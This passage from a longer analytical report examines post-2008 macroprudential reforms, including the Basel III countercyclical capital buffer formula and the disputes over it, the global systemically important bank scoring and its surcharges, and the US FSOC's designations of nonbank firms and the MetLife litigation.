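Regulators scaled back even the proposals they adopted. The countercyclical buffer normally adds at most 2.5 percentage points to a bank's capital requirement, and national authorities decide when to use it, with the credit-to-GDP gap only as a guide. Under Basel III, an ordinary bank's total requirement in a boom comes to 13% of risk-weighted assets (a minimum of 8% plus two buffers of 2.5%), compared with 32% in Persaud's example. The Geneva Report's preference for rules survived better in the capital conservation buffer, which every bank must maintain. A bank that uses part of this buffer must retain between 40% and 100% of its profits, depending on how much it has used, which is similar to the ladder of penalties.

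The idea of regulating herds led mainly to reporting requirements. Dodd-Frank made large hedge fund managers register and report their positions, but set no general limit on their leverage. The EU gave national authorities the power to impose such limits. The Risk Map was also adopted only in part. Regulators began to collect more data on the largest banks and gave firms standard identification codes, but never adopted a worldwide rule linking the data to capital requirements.

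Europe set up new institutions before it created new regulatory tools. In September 2009, only seven months after de Larosière's group reported, the European Commission proposed a law to create the ESRB (EU Monitor, *Community macro prudential oversight of the financial system*, 2009). The new body could issue warnings and recommendations but had no binding tools.

The tax came closer to adoption than the other failed proposals. In September 2009 the G20 leaders asked the IMF how banks could contribute to the cost of rescues, and the IMF recommended a levy. Canada, whose banks had not needed such rescues, led the opposition, and at the Toronto summit in June 2010 the leaders left each country to decide. That month, American negotiators removed a $19 billion levy on large financial firms from the Dodd-Frank bill to win the last Senate votes they needed. Britain introduced a levy in 2011 that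 charged long-term funding at half the normal rate. This discouraged short-term borrowing a little, but the levy did not measure each bank's contribution to systemic risk.

### What the successful proposals had in common

The proposals that fared best mostly changed existing instruments. Banks already calculated capital ratios and supervisors already enforced them, so a buffer or a leverage limit meant new numbers in a familiar procedure. Capital insurance, by contrast, required a new market, with insurers that could survive the crisis they were insuring against.

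Many of these proposals also had a body ready to adopt them. The Basel Committee could agree on a standard that its members then put into effect at home without a treaty, whereas a tax needed a vote in each legislature. Mark-to-funding depended on accounting boards, whose main duty is to give investors comparable figures, but it would have led two banks to report different values for the same security. The boards did act on the Financial Stability Forum's more modest request and now require banks to set money aside for expected loan losses, though the international version of the rule took effect only in 2018.

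The availability of data also affected what became of the proposals. Most countries had decades of figures on credit and GDP, but the maturity factor needed estimates of how long each asset would take to sell in a crisis, and the Risk Map needed records of cross-border debts that nobody had collected. The Basel Committee did not finish its stable funding ratio until 2014.

Several authors had access to policymakers. Volcker was advising President Obama when Obama endorsed the trading ban in January 2010. Turner ran a regulator and could argue for his proposals at the Financial Stability Forum. Jörg Asmussen and Jens Weidmann, who served on Issing's committee, were senior German government officials. But access cannot fully explain which proposals were adopted. The same five people proposed both the credit growth factor and mark-to-funding, which had different outcomes, and the levy failed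 despite the IMF's support.

The G20 summits set deadlines for reform. In November 2008 the leaders asked for recommendations on procyclicality by the end of March 2009. In April 2009 they endorsed rules that would, in words Persaud quotes, "dampen rather than amplify the financial and economic cycle". In September they gave regulators until the end of 2010 to agree new capital rules, and in November 2010 they endorsed Basel III. The deadlines favoured proposals that officials could draft quickly from existing standards. As the dispute over the levy showed, the deadlines could not settle a conflict of interest between governments.

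The best explanation for which proposals were adopted is whether they could use an existing instrument that some body already had authority over. The Volcker rule and the new councils are exceptions, since they needed legislation and still passed. Feasibility also influenced what people proposed. Brunnermeier and colleagues chose capital requirements over a tax because they expected a tax to fail, so the success of capital requirements partly reflects their political judgement.

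### New ideas, bank lobbying or a hard problem

Researchers disagree about how much changed. Baker (2017), in *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation*, describes the rise of macroprudential thinking as an insiders' coup. Before the crisis, most regulators believed that markets price risk well if they have enough information. The crash discredited that belief, and a small group of central bank officials and economists had an alternative ready. They already sat on the committees that advised politicians, or knew people who did. Paul Tucker, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, compared the change to a "Gestalt flip", in which a viewer suddenly sees a different image in the same picture.

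Baker explains the speed of the change. The Basel Committee had played down Crockett's concern about procyclicality in 2000, but in 2009 it recommended capital buffers for use in periods of stress. Baker was more cautious about how far the new thinking had spread. American officials kept more faith in markets and focused on whether individual firms could withstand a shock, while British officials worried more about the financial system as a source of shocks. He also noted in a set of slides, *The Bankers' Paradox*, that central banks had designed a policy that gave them more power. The ECB's lobbying for a role in the new European council fits that description.

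Others think the change had little substance. According to the slides for ODI's *Book Launch Taming the Cycles of Finance*, Eric Helleiner treated the new language as little more than rhetoric, and Geoffrey Underhill argued that the financial industry was powerful enough to filter out the stronger ideas. There is evidence of pressure from the industry. In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, forecast that the reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015. The following month the Basel Committee put off the binding leverage and stable funding requirements until 2018.

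The delay is weaker evidence of lobbying than it looks, because strong supporters of reform also wanted to phase in the rules. The FSA recommended a careful transition in 2009 so that banks would keep lending through the recession. Several European governments also resisted high requirements, regardless of what their banks asked for, because those banks were short of capital.

The problem was also hard in itself. Bank of England officials quoted by Baker compared macroprudential policy in 2011 with monetary policy just after the Second World War, when policymakers had patchy data, incomplete theory and almost no experience. Some practitioners had told Brunnermeier and colleagues that their multipliers were too complex to operate. These doubts help explain why the credit growth factor became a buffer that authorities could use at their discretion, and why a simpler ratio replaced the maturity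 factor. They explain less about the bank levy, since Britain was charging one by January 2011.

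## The countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer is the part of Basel III closest to what Crockett proposed in 2000. National authorities can set it at up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets in a boom and release it in a crisis. Its main aim, according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), is to keep banks able to lend through a crisis that follows a credit boom. The extra capital may also slow the boom by making loans more expensive, but the Committee treats this as a side benefit.

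### How the formula works

The calculation starts with the ratio of private credit to GDP. The Committee counted all borrowing by households and non-financial businesses, including bonds and loans from nonbanks and foreign lenders, because banks can suffer in a bust even if others did most of the lending. It left out government debt because that tends to fall in booms and rise in slumps, which would have weakened the signal.

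In many countries credit has grown faster than GDP for decades, so a high ratio is not alarming in itself. The Committee therefore compares the ratio with its long-run trend. It estimates the trend with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard statistical method that finds the line with the smallest value of:

*sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²*

The first sum is small if the trend stays close to the data, and the second is small if the trend is nearly straight. The smoothing parameter, λ, sets the balance between them. Economists who study business cycles use 1,600. The Committee chose 400,000, which suits credit cycles about four times as long as business cycles and produces a trend that bends very slowly. Its filter is also one-sided: the trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, because an authority would have had no later data at the time.

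The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio minus its trend, in percentage points. A simple formula turns the gap into a suggested buffer rate, known as the buffer guide:

*buffer guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8*

The guide is zero for any gap below 2 and stays at 2.5% for any gap above 10. A gap of 6 lies halfway between the two thresholds and gives 1.25%. The Committee's figures for Britain before the crisis produce these results:

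| Quarter | Credit-to-GDP ratio | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006, third | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

Britain's buffer guide would have first reached its maximum a year before the crisis began in the summer of 2007. Banks can have up to a year to meet an increase, so the full buffer might have been in place only just in time.

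A bank that lends in several countries needs an average of their rates, weighted by where its borrowers are. Suppose that £45 of the example bank's £60 of risk-weighted assets comes from lending at home, where the gap is 6 and the rate is 1.25%. The other £15 comes from lending in a country with a gap of 12 and a rate of 2.5%. The bank's rate is ¾ × 1.25% + ¼ × 2.5%, or about 1.56%, so its buffer is £0.94.

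Releasing the buffer can reduce forced sales. In the earlier example, the bank lost £2 and had to sell £18 of business loans to get its capital ratio back to 10%. If that 10% had included the buffer and both countries had released it, the bank could have aimed for about 8.4% and sold less than £11 of loans.

### Guided discretion, notice and reciprocity

The authorities must calculate the guide and publish it regularly, but they do not have to follow it. They set the actual rate by judgement and explain their reasons. Economists call this guided discretion. The Basel Committee told them to check the gap against other evidence, such as property prices, the interest rates that banks pay to borrow, and borrowers' ability to repay. It also warned that the gap can widen just because GDP has fallen.

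An authority announces an increase in the buffer up to 12 months ahead, so that banks can retain profits or issue shares instead of cutting their lending. A reduction takes effect at once. The Committee recommends that authorities say how long they expect a reduction to last, because a bank that expects the requirement to return within months may be afraid to use the freed capital.

According to the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* (2026), a bank that falls short of the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Some banks would cut lending rather than risk these limits. Authorities therefore release the buffer, which removes the threshold, instead of simply telling banks to use it.

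Reciprocity means foreign lenders must apply the rate of the country they lend to. If Sweden has a rate of 2%, German supervisors must make a German bank apply 2% to its Swedish loans. Without this rule, foreign banks could undercut Swedish ones and take over the lending that Sweden wanted to restrain. A foreign bank's home supervisor may require more than the Swedish rate but not less. A country may set a rate above 2.5%, but other countries do not have to enforce the excess.

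### Why the Committee chose the gap

The choice rested largely on work by BIS economists. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared indicators by how many crises each would have predicted and how often it would have raised a false alarm. A credit-to-GDP gap above 10 percentage points came before 67% of crises, with false alarms in about 11% of other periods. The equivalent gap for property prices came before 77% of crises but raised false alarms about 25% of the time.

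Other candidates had more specific faults. Property and share prices tended to fall back towards their trends well before a crisis, so a rule using them would have released the buffer too early. Bank losses are low throughout a boom, whether the boom is mild or dangerous. Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, fell before 2007 and then rose quickly. But in the United States, a rule using them would have set a larger buffer before the mild recession of 2001 than before the crisis of 2007.

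Drehmann and colleagues found that no single indicator worked well for signalling both when to build up the buffer and when to release it. Credit rises for years before a crisis but stays high after it starts, while spreads jump as soon as banks get into trouble. The Committee therefore gave authorities a formula for the build-up and left the release to their judgement.

The Committee based the thresholds on past crises. The lower one had to be low enough for the guide to rise above zero two or three years before a crisis, and the upper one low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before crises as severe as Japan's in the early 1990s. In the nine most severe crises in the Committee's sample, the gap averaged 17 points in the year before the crisis. But it gave no warning in Germany, where it averaged −11 points in the year before the 2007 crisis, because German banks lost money mainly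 on foreign assets. The weighted average of national rates would have helped, but only to the extent that the banks' exposures were in countries with buffers.

### The dispute over the indicator

Soon after the Committee published the formula, Repullo and Saurina (2011) argued in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III* that it would make booms and busts worse. They compared the gap with GDP growth in seven large economies from 1986 to 2009 and found that the two mostly moved in opposite directions, with an average correlation of −0.21, and −0.58 in Britain. On their data, Britain's gap was almost 30 points in 2009, so the formula would have required the maximum buffer in the middle of a deep recession.

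They gave two reasons. Firms draw on credit lines when sales fall, so credit stays high while GDP shrinks. The ratio then takes time to drop back to its trend. Repullo and Saurina said the gap failed the medical maxim "First, do no harm." The size of the problem depends on the data, though. The correlation for the United States was 0.30 with one measure of credit and −0.23 with another.

Their alternative would have adjusted the minimum capital requirement itself, which rises in recessions because banks' estimates of default risk rise. In earlier work on Spanish business loans, they and a colleague had estimated that the Basel II requirement would have been 7.6% of loans in the boom year of 2006 and 11.9% in the recession year of 1993. They proposed multiplying the requirement by a factor that depended on GDP growth and left supervisors no discretion. The factor would be 1 when growth was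 at its long-run average, above 1 when growth was higher and below 1 when it was lower.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) of the BIS replied in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* that the buffer exists to protect banks from financial crises, not to smooth the business cycle. Across 53 countries from 1980 to 2013, they found only a small negative correlation between the gap and GDP growth. It came mainly from periods when the gap was too low to call for a buffer and from periods after a crisis, when authorities would already have released it. Without those periods, the correlation was positive or indistinguishable from zero.

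The reply answers the claim that the buffer would be procyclical in practice, if authorities release it in time. Repullo and Saurina doubted that they would, because they expected supervisors worried about bank failures to resist lowering capital requirements in a downturn, and investors to take a release as a sign of trouble. In March 2020, many authorities cut their buffer rates within weeks, which counts against this prediction. But they were responding to a pandemic that nobody could blame on banks or their supervisors, and they may find it harder to release the buffer in a crisis that starts with bad loans.

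Another objection was that the gap is hard to measure in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, calculated the American gap as it would have looked at the time, and again with all the data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. The main cause was that, at the end of a data series, no filter can separate a temporary credit boom from a lasting change in the trend. Corrections to the credit and GDP figures contributed little.

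For late 2001 and mid-2003, several methods gave a real-time gap large enough to call for a buffer, but the gap calculated in hindsight was too small. Edge and Meisenzahl estimated the effects of mistakenly requiring a buffer of 2 percentage points. If banks had also wanted a safety margin of one point, they would have been $67 billion short of capital in 2003. An earlier study found that banks cut lending by $1.86 for each dollar of missing capital, which would imply about $125 billion less lending. The effect on loan interest rates would have been modest.

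These revisions weaken the case for the gap less than they seem to. The BIS tests used the one-sided trend, so they measured the gap's record as a warning signal using only the data available at the time. A policymaker needs to know whether a high reading tends to come before a crisis, even if economists later revise the trend. The 2003 signal was early, but it is debatable whether it was a false alarm, since a severe crisis followed four years later.

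Lof and Jylhä (2019) later found in *Mind the Basel Gap* that the credit-to-GDP gap is almost equivalent to the change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous 16 quarters. If so, estimating the trend adds little to measuring how much the ratio has changed in four years. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, Drehmann and another BIS economist, James Yetman, accepted that the filter can create misleading movements but found that the proposed replacements had problems too.

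Drehmann and Tsatsaronis wrote that the role of the credit-to-GDP gap was to "inform, rather than dictate" decisions. In their comparison of six indicators across 26 countries, the gap gave the best warning two to five years before a crisis, but the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments did better closer to the crisis. No country has had enough banking crises for economists to test reliably whether the gap works there.

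In *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* (2020), the political economist Bart Stellinga gave a deeper reason why there is no settled rule. If risk arises from the behaviour of banks, borrowers and regulators, as Crockett held, then it changes as they respond to one another and to the rules. An authority therefore cannot measure it once and fix the right response in advance. Suppose credit booms preceded most past crises, and regulators start to require more capital in every boom. Banks become safer in booms, lending may move elsewhere, and a gap of 10 no longer indicates the same risk as it did in the data behind the formula.

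Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had also foreseen that the gap might predict crises less well once authorities used it, but they saw this as a possible sign of success, since fewer crises would follow large gaps if the buffers worked. A similar pattern would appear if the indicator had stopped working, and crises are so rare that it could take decades to tell the difference.

### The positive neutral rate

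Many authorities have since stopped waiting for the gap to widen. They set a positive neutral rate, a buffer that banks must have even when risks are neither low nor high. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) lists 17 countries and territories that had adopted this approach or were introducing it. The dates in 2026 were plans at the time:

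| Target rate in normal times | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom, Poland (from September 2026) |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa (from January 2026), Spain (from October 2026) |
| 0.5% | Greece (from October 2026) |

The European count is higher because it includes countries outside the EU and more recent adopters. The ESRB (2025), in a joint report with the ECB, found 17 adopters in the European Economic Area alone. Denmark and Norway have no formal neutral target but also raise the buffer early.

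One motive for building the buffer early is that some shocks have nothing to do with credit. The Bank of England cut its buffer rate after the 2016 vote to leave the EU and again at the start of the pandemic, and it could not have foreseen either event from credit indicators. Another motive is that authorities may spot a boom too late, especially if banks then need a year to raise capital. Starting early also lets banks build the buffer gradually, at lower cost.

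Authorities base the neutral rate mainly on estimates of possible losses and give little weight to the credit-to-GDP gap. The Dutch central bank started from the €12 billion that Dutch banks lost at the worst point between 2007 and 2016, then chose a rate large enough to release in stages. The Bank of England used stress tests, past losses and academic research. It also estimated that British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5% to 5% in 2007 to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The formula's maximum of 2.5% would therefore have been too low in the kind of crisis it was designed for.

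Rates in 2026 show how far practice has moved from the formula. Bulgaria kept its rate at 2% for the fourth quarter even though credit was lower than usual relative to GDP, according to BTA's *Bulgaria's Central Bank Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate for Banks at 2%*. Cyprus has had a rate of 1.5% since January, half a point above its neutral target, and Cyprus Mail's *CBC maintains countercyclical capital buffer at 1.5 per cent* (2026) reports that the central bank has decided to keep it there. The ESRB and ECB want EU law to give the credit-to-GDP gap less prominence, partly because some countries see the current wording as an obstacle to a neutral rate.

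The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) still tells authorities to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap, but a footnote says they may introduce a neutral buffer rate.

By contrast, the United States has kept its rate at zero since the buffer took effect there in 2016. The Federal Reserve's policy is to raise the rate only when risks are meaningfully above normal. In 2019 its vice chair for supervision, Randal Quarles, argued that other American capital requirements were already high enough for normal times, while another governor, Lael Brainard, voted against keeping the buffer at zero. The American credit-to-GDP gap was negative for most of the 2010s, so the formula would usually have given zero as well. Because the rate was zero, the United States had no countercyclical buffer to release in March 2020.

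### Rules, discretion and inaction bias

The neutral rate is partly a remedy for inaction bias, the tendency to delay action during a boom, which White and the Geneva Report had warned about. Money and Banking's 2014 commentary *Time-varying Capital Requirements* predicted that leaving the buffer to regulators' discretion would probably not work. GlobalCapital's *ECB bemoans states' missing capital buffers* reports that an ECB supervisor later criticised European governments for failing to introduce buffers during an upswing.

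Inaction bias is hard to prove from a low buffer alone. A regulator who keeps the rate at zero may be avoiding a fight with banks or may sincerely believe that credit is not excessive, and the credit-to-GDP gap is too imprecise to show which. This is a weakness of guided discretion. The formula was supposed to make regulators explain their departures from it, but they can often justify these by citing the gap's well-known faults.

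If a regulator delays, a neutral rate of 2% still leaves banks with most of the maximum buffer the formula could have required, whereas the original design left them with no buffer. The neutral rate is a simple standing rule for normal times, so regulators no longer need to identify a boom before banks start building capital. They can still use their discretion to raise the rate further if they see one.

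The drawback is that banks must fund the buffer in every normal year, even when no crisis is coming. A neutral rate that never changed would be just another permanent capital requirement. Authorities must also rebuild the buffer after each release, when banks may still be weak and the next crisis seems far away.

Some authorities still raise rates in response to rising risk. In *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*, Jyotsna V reports that the bank raised its rate from 1.25% to 1.5%, citing strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices. The ECB's *Macroprudential measures* (2026) lists increases to 1.25% in Lithuania and 2.25% in Croatia. Because of the notice period, none of the three increases takes effect before July 2027.

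## Designating systemically important banks and other firms

Some firms add far more to systemic risk than others. The countercyclical buffer does not address this cross-sectional dimension, so regulators also need a list of those firms. A designation is an official finding that a named firm is systemically important, and it subjects the firm to stricter rules.

International regulators use a published formula to designate the largest banks. A council of regulators decides case by case whether to designate American nonbanks, such as insurers and private lenders. It has designated four, and none of those designations is still in force.

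### How the score works

A bank becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) when its score reaches a cut-off. The Basel Committee designed the score to measure how much harm the bank's failure would do, and left out how likely the failure is. The score has five equally weighted categories and 13 indicators:

| Category | Indicators | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, as in the leverage ratio | 20% |
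| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities | 10% each |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms; debts to them; securities issued | 6.67% each |
| Substitutability | Assets looked after for customers (custody); payments | 6.67% each |
| | Securities underwritten; trading volume | 3.33% each |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives; assets with no market price; securities held for trading or sale | 6.67% each |

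Substitutability refers to how easily customers could get the same service elsewhere if the bank failed.

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. Suppose a bank accounts for 6% of the sample's claims on other financial firms, 5% of the debts to them and 4% of the securities issued. Its share for interconnectedness is the average, 5%. If its other shares are 4% for size, 3% for cross-border activity, 2% for substitutability and 1% for complexity, the average of all five categories is 3%. The Committee expresses this in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so the bank scores 300. It caps the substitutability category at 500 points because a few banks dominate custody and payments.

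The cut-off is 130 points. Scores above that fall into buckets 100 points wide, and each bucket has a surcharge that the bank must meet with CET1, on top of its other requirements. A bank with a score of 300 is in bucket 2, so its surcharge is 1.5% of risk-weighted assets, or £15 billion if those assets total £1 trillion.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which replaced the Financial Stability Forum in 2009, published the latest list on 25 November 2026:

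| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Mitsubishi UFJ, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

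The same 29 banks were on the list in 2025. According to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026), BNP Paribas was the only bank to move up a bucket and Mitsubishi UFJ the only one to move down. The Committee left the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it.

A new score takes two years to affect a bank's capital. BNP Paribas (2026) announced that its 2% surcharge, based on end-2025 figures, will apply from January 2028.

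The surcharge was one of several measures. The FSB published the first list in November 2011 alongside a wider set of policies against systemic risk and moral hazard, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). G-SIBs must now also issue debt that authorities can write off or convert into shares if the bank fails, and prepare plans for their own failure. Designation does not rule out failure; Credit Suisse was on the list when it collapsed in 2023.

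### Why the surcharge rises with the score

The surcharges are macroprudential capital requirements of the kind Crockett described. The Committee based them partly on the expected impact approach. The expected harm from a bank is the probability that it fails multiplied by the damage its failure would do. If a G-SIB's failure would do twice as much damage as that of a large bank just below the cut-off, the G-SIB should be half as likely to fail.

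If each extra percentage point of capital reduced a bank's chance of failure by 37%, an extra 1.5 points would halve it (0.63^1.5 ≈ 0.5). Nobody knows this relationship precisely for very large banks, because they rarely fail, so the Committee also relied on judgement.

Each bank's score under the Basel formula is a share of a total. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change, although the system would probably be riskier. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by giving American banks a second score, which uses fixed multipliers instead of shares and counts reliance on short-term funding. Each bank must meet the higher of the two resulting surcharges. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, reports that six American banks face a higher surcharge under the American rules than under the Basel method, though Federal Reserve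 proposals could narrow the gap.

### Window dressing

The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals and each bank's indicators (Basel Committee, 2025, for the previous year's list), so a bank can estimate its score and see how close it is to the next bucket. Most of the indicators measure the balance sheet only on the last day of the year, so a bank can reduce its surcharge by shrinking for a few days in December, a practice regulators call window dressing.

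Suppose a bank scores 239 points and holds 6% of the sample's privately negotiated derivatives. That share is 600 basis points, and the indicator has a weight of one fifteenth, so it contributes 40 points to the score. If the bank cancels a quarter of these contracts or lets them expire before 31 December, its score falls by about 10 points to 229, just inside bucket 1. Its surcharge then falls from 1.5% to 1%, which reduces its required capital by £5 billion if it has £1 trillion of risk-weighted assets. The bank can enter into new contracts in January to replace the ones it shed.

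Banks appear to do this on a large scale. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'* reports research by the Committee that attributed around half of the year-end contractions at G-SIBs to window dressing and found sizeable adjustments, particularly in derivatives. The estimate depends on separating this motive from other causes of year-end contractions, since banks also tidy up their balance sheets for investors and customers trade less over the holidays.

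The practice leaves a bank with less capital than its usual activities require. It can also disrupt markets, because borrowers who depend on short-term funding from large banks may struggle to get it when several of those banks shrink at once.

Retail Banker International reports that the Basel Committee asked for views on replacing year-end figures with averages, and preferred daily averages. With averages, the bank in the example would have to cut its derivatives by a quarter for the whole year to lose the 10 points, and it would then actually be less complex. In October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments to curb window dressing and began a consultation on the scoring method.

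Reporting data more often would mean more work for banks, and the Committee is also considering which banks should have to report. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising the size threshold to €350 billion would cut the number of banks with additional reporting duties by 60%.

### The American power over nonbanks

Some of the firms at the centre of the 2008 crisis were not banks. The insurer AIG had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, and no bank supervisor had set its capital. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act therefore allows the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of American financial regulators led by the Treasury secretary, to place a nonbank under Federal Reserve supervision.

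The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, proposed in March 2026, sets out the two legal grounds for designating a nonbank firm. The first is that "material financial distress" at the firm could threaten the financial stability of the United States. The second, which does not require the Council to assume the firm is in distress, is that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the firm's activities could threaten that stability.

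A designation requires the votes of at least two thirds of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's voting members in office, including the chair. That is seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. The Treasury secretary, as chair, can therefore block any designation, so the use of the power depends heavily on who is president.

After FSOC designates a firm, the Federal Reserve supervises it and sets its prudential standards, which can cover capital, liquidity, stress tests and plans for an orderly failure. FSOC must review the designation every year. The firm can ask for a hearing before the designation becomes final and challenge it in court afterwards.

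FSOC's 2012 guidance set out a three-stage review instead of a score like the one for banks. FSOC first looked for firms with at least $50 billion of assets that also exceeded one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt or assets of more than 15 times capital. It then studied those firms in the next two stages.

### Four designations

| Firm | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
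| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC withdrew it |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC withdrew it after the firm had shrunk |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC withdrew it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge overturned it |

GE Capital, the lending arm of the industrial company General Electric, had more than $500 billion of assets and relied on investors who could stop lending at short notice. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and seek an end to the designation. By June 2016 GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half and its short-term borrowing by much more, and FSOC ended the designation.

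This was arguably the power's clearest success, since the threat of permanent supervision gave the firm a reason to become less dangerous. But General Electric had other reasons, such as investors wanting it to concentrate on manufacturing. The loans also stayed in the financial system. Buyers included Wells Fargo (itself a G-SIB), the investment firm Blackstone and Canada's public pension fund. Some of the lending moved to firms with steadier funding, and some to other nonbanks.

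AIG did not contest its designation. It had also shrunk by the time FSOC voted to release it in 2017, but three of the nine members who voted wanted to keep it under supervision. Prudential had appealed to FSOC in 2013 and lost, and it was no smaller when FSOC released it five years later. By then FSOC had studied more closely how fast policyholders might withdraw their money, and no longer thought that Prudential's distress could cause enough damage. The council's membership had also changed with the presidency. It is hard to say how much of the new conclusion came from the analysis rather than the new members.

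### MetLife v. FSOC

MetLife was the only one of the four to sue. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled that FSOC had acted arbitrarily, and gave three main reasons.

The judge's first objection concerned FSOC's 2012 guidance. The guidance listed six factors and indicated that three of them (leverage, funding mismatch and existing regulation) would help show how vulnerable a firm was to distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC assumed the firm was in distress and considered only the consequences. The judge held that an agency may change its approach but must acknowledge and explain the change.

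She also found that FSOC had not properly estimated the damage. It had shown that other firms were exposed to MetLife and that MetLife might have to sell assets quickly, but not how large the losses would be or how they would destabilise markets.

Finally, FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an environmental regulator should have considered costs before deciding to regulate power stations. She added that heavy costs could make a firm more fragile.

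FSOC's best defence for not estimating the likelihood of distress was the wording of the law. The legal test is whether distress at a firm "could pose a threat", which seems to take the distress as given. The Basel Committee makes the same assumption when it scores banks. Assuming distress is also practical, because the tests of SRISK and CoVaR showed that market-based measures predict poorly during expansions. An estimate of likelihood may therefore be most reassuring just when risk is building up. The judge's criticism of the damage estimate is harder to answer. FSOC was imposing large costs on one company, and a list of ways losses might spread does not show that they would be severe.

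The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, under a new administration. No higher court decided whether the judge was right, and her ruling does not bind other courts. FSOC nonetheless adopted much of her reasoning in 2019.

### Guidance from 2012 to 2026

The law has stayed the same, but FSOC has repeatedly changed how it intends to apply it:

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
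|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must FSOC try to regulate activities first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate estimate of the likelihood of distress? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat? | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |

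Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, said in 2023 that by some estimates the 2019 procedure would have taken six years for one firm. The 2026 proposal would bring back most of that procedure and add to it. When FSOC thinks a firm may be a threat, it would first identify steps that the firm or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to deal with the risk within 180 days. FSOC would also consider whether regulation holds back economic growth, and treat that as a possible risk to financial stability.

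The cost-benefit test would be difficult to pass. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $1 trillion, and designation would reduce the chance of failure from 0.5% to 0.3% a year. The expected benefit is $2 billion a year. If the true reduction is from 0.1% to 0.06%, the benefit is only $400 million. No method can reliably distinguish between these probabilities, while the firm can document its compliance costs in detail. White thought this imbalance would discourage regulators from acting in a boom.

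FSOC has allowed for part of this problem. It would consider benefits that it cannot quantify, and would estimate a firm's likelihood of distress assuming a weak economy and an already stressed financial industry. It would not have to show that the firm is likely to get into trouble.

The proposal was still not final on 30 July 2026, when government auditors reported on the designation process, and FSOC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. Their report, the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), covers December 2019 to July 2024. FSOC's committee on nonbank designations never met during that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings.

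FSOC said that the committee had nothing to do because no company had been selected for possible designation, and that two other committees met regularly to monitor risks. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight found no fault with FSOC's efforts to meet its legal duty. It suggested changing the charter so that the committee meets only when a company is under in-depth review. Because of the pending proposal, it did not judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate.

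The 2019 guidance cannot fully explain the lack of designations. FSOC replaced it in November 2023, and the Biden administration designated no firms in its remaining 14 months, even though the new rules made it easier. That was a short time, though, since the last stage of the MetLife review alone had taken 17 months.

### Firms or activities

The disagreement behind these reversals goes back to the Geneva Report's distinction between firms that are systemic on their own and firms that are systemic as part of a herd. Designation suits the first kind, but regulating a herd requires rules on the activity wherever it takes place, because designating one hedge fund would do little about the rest.

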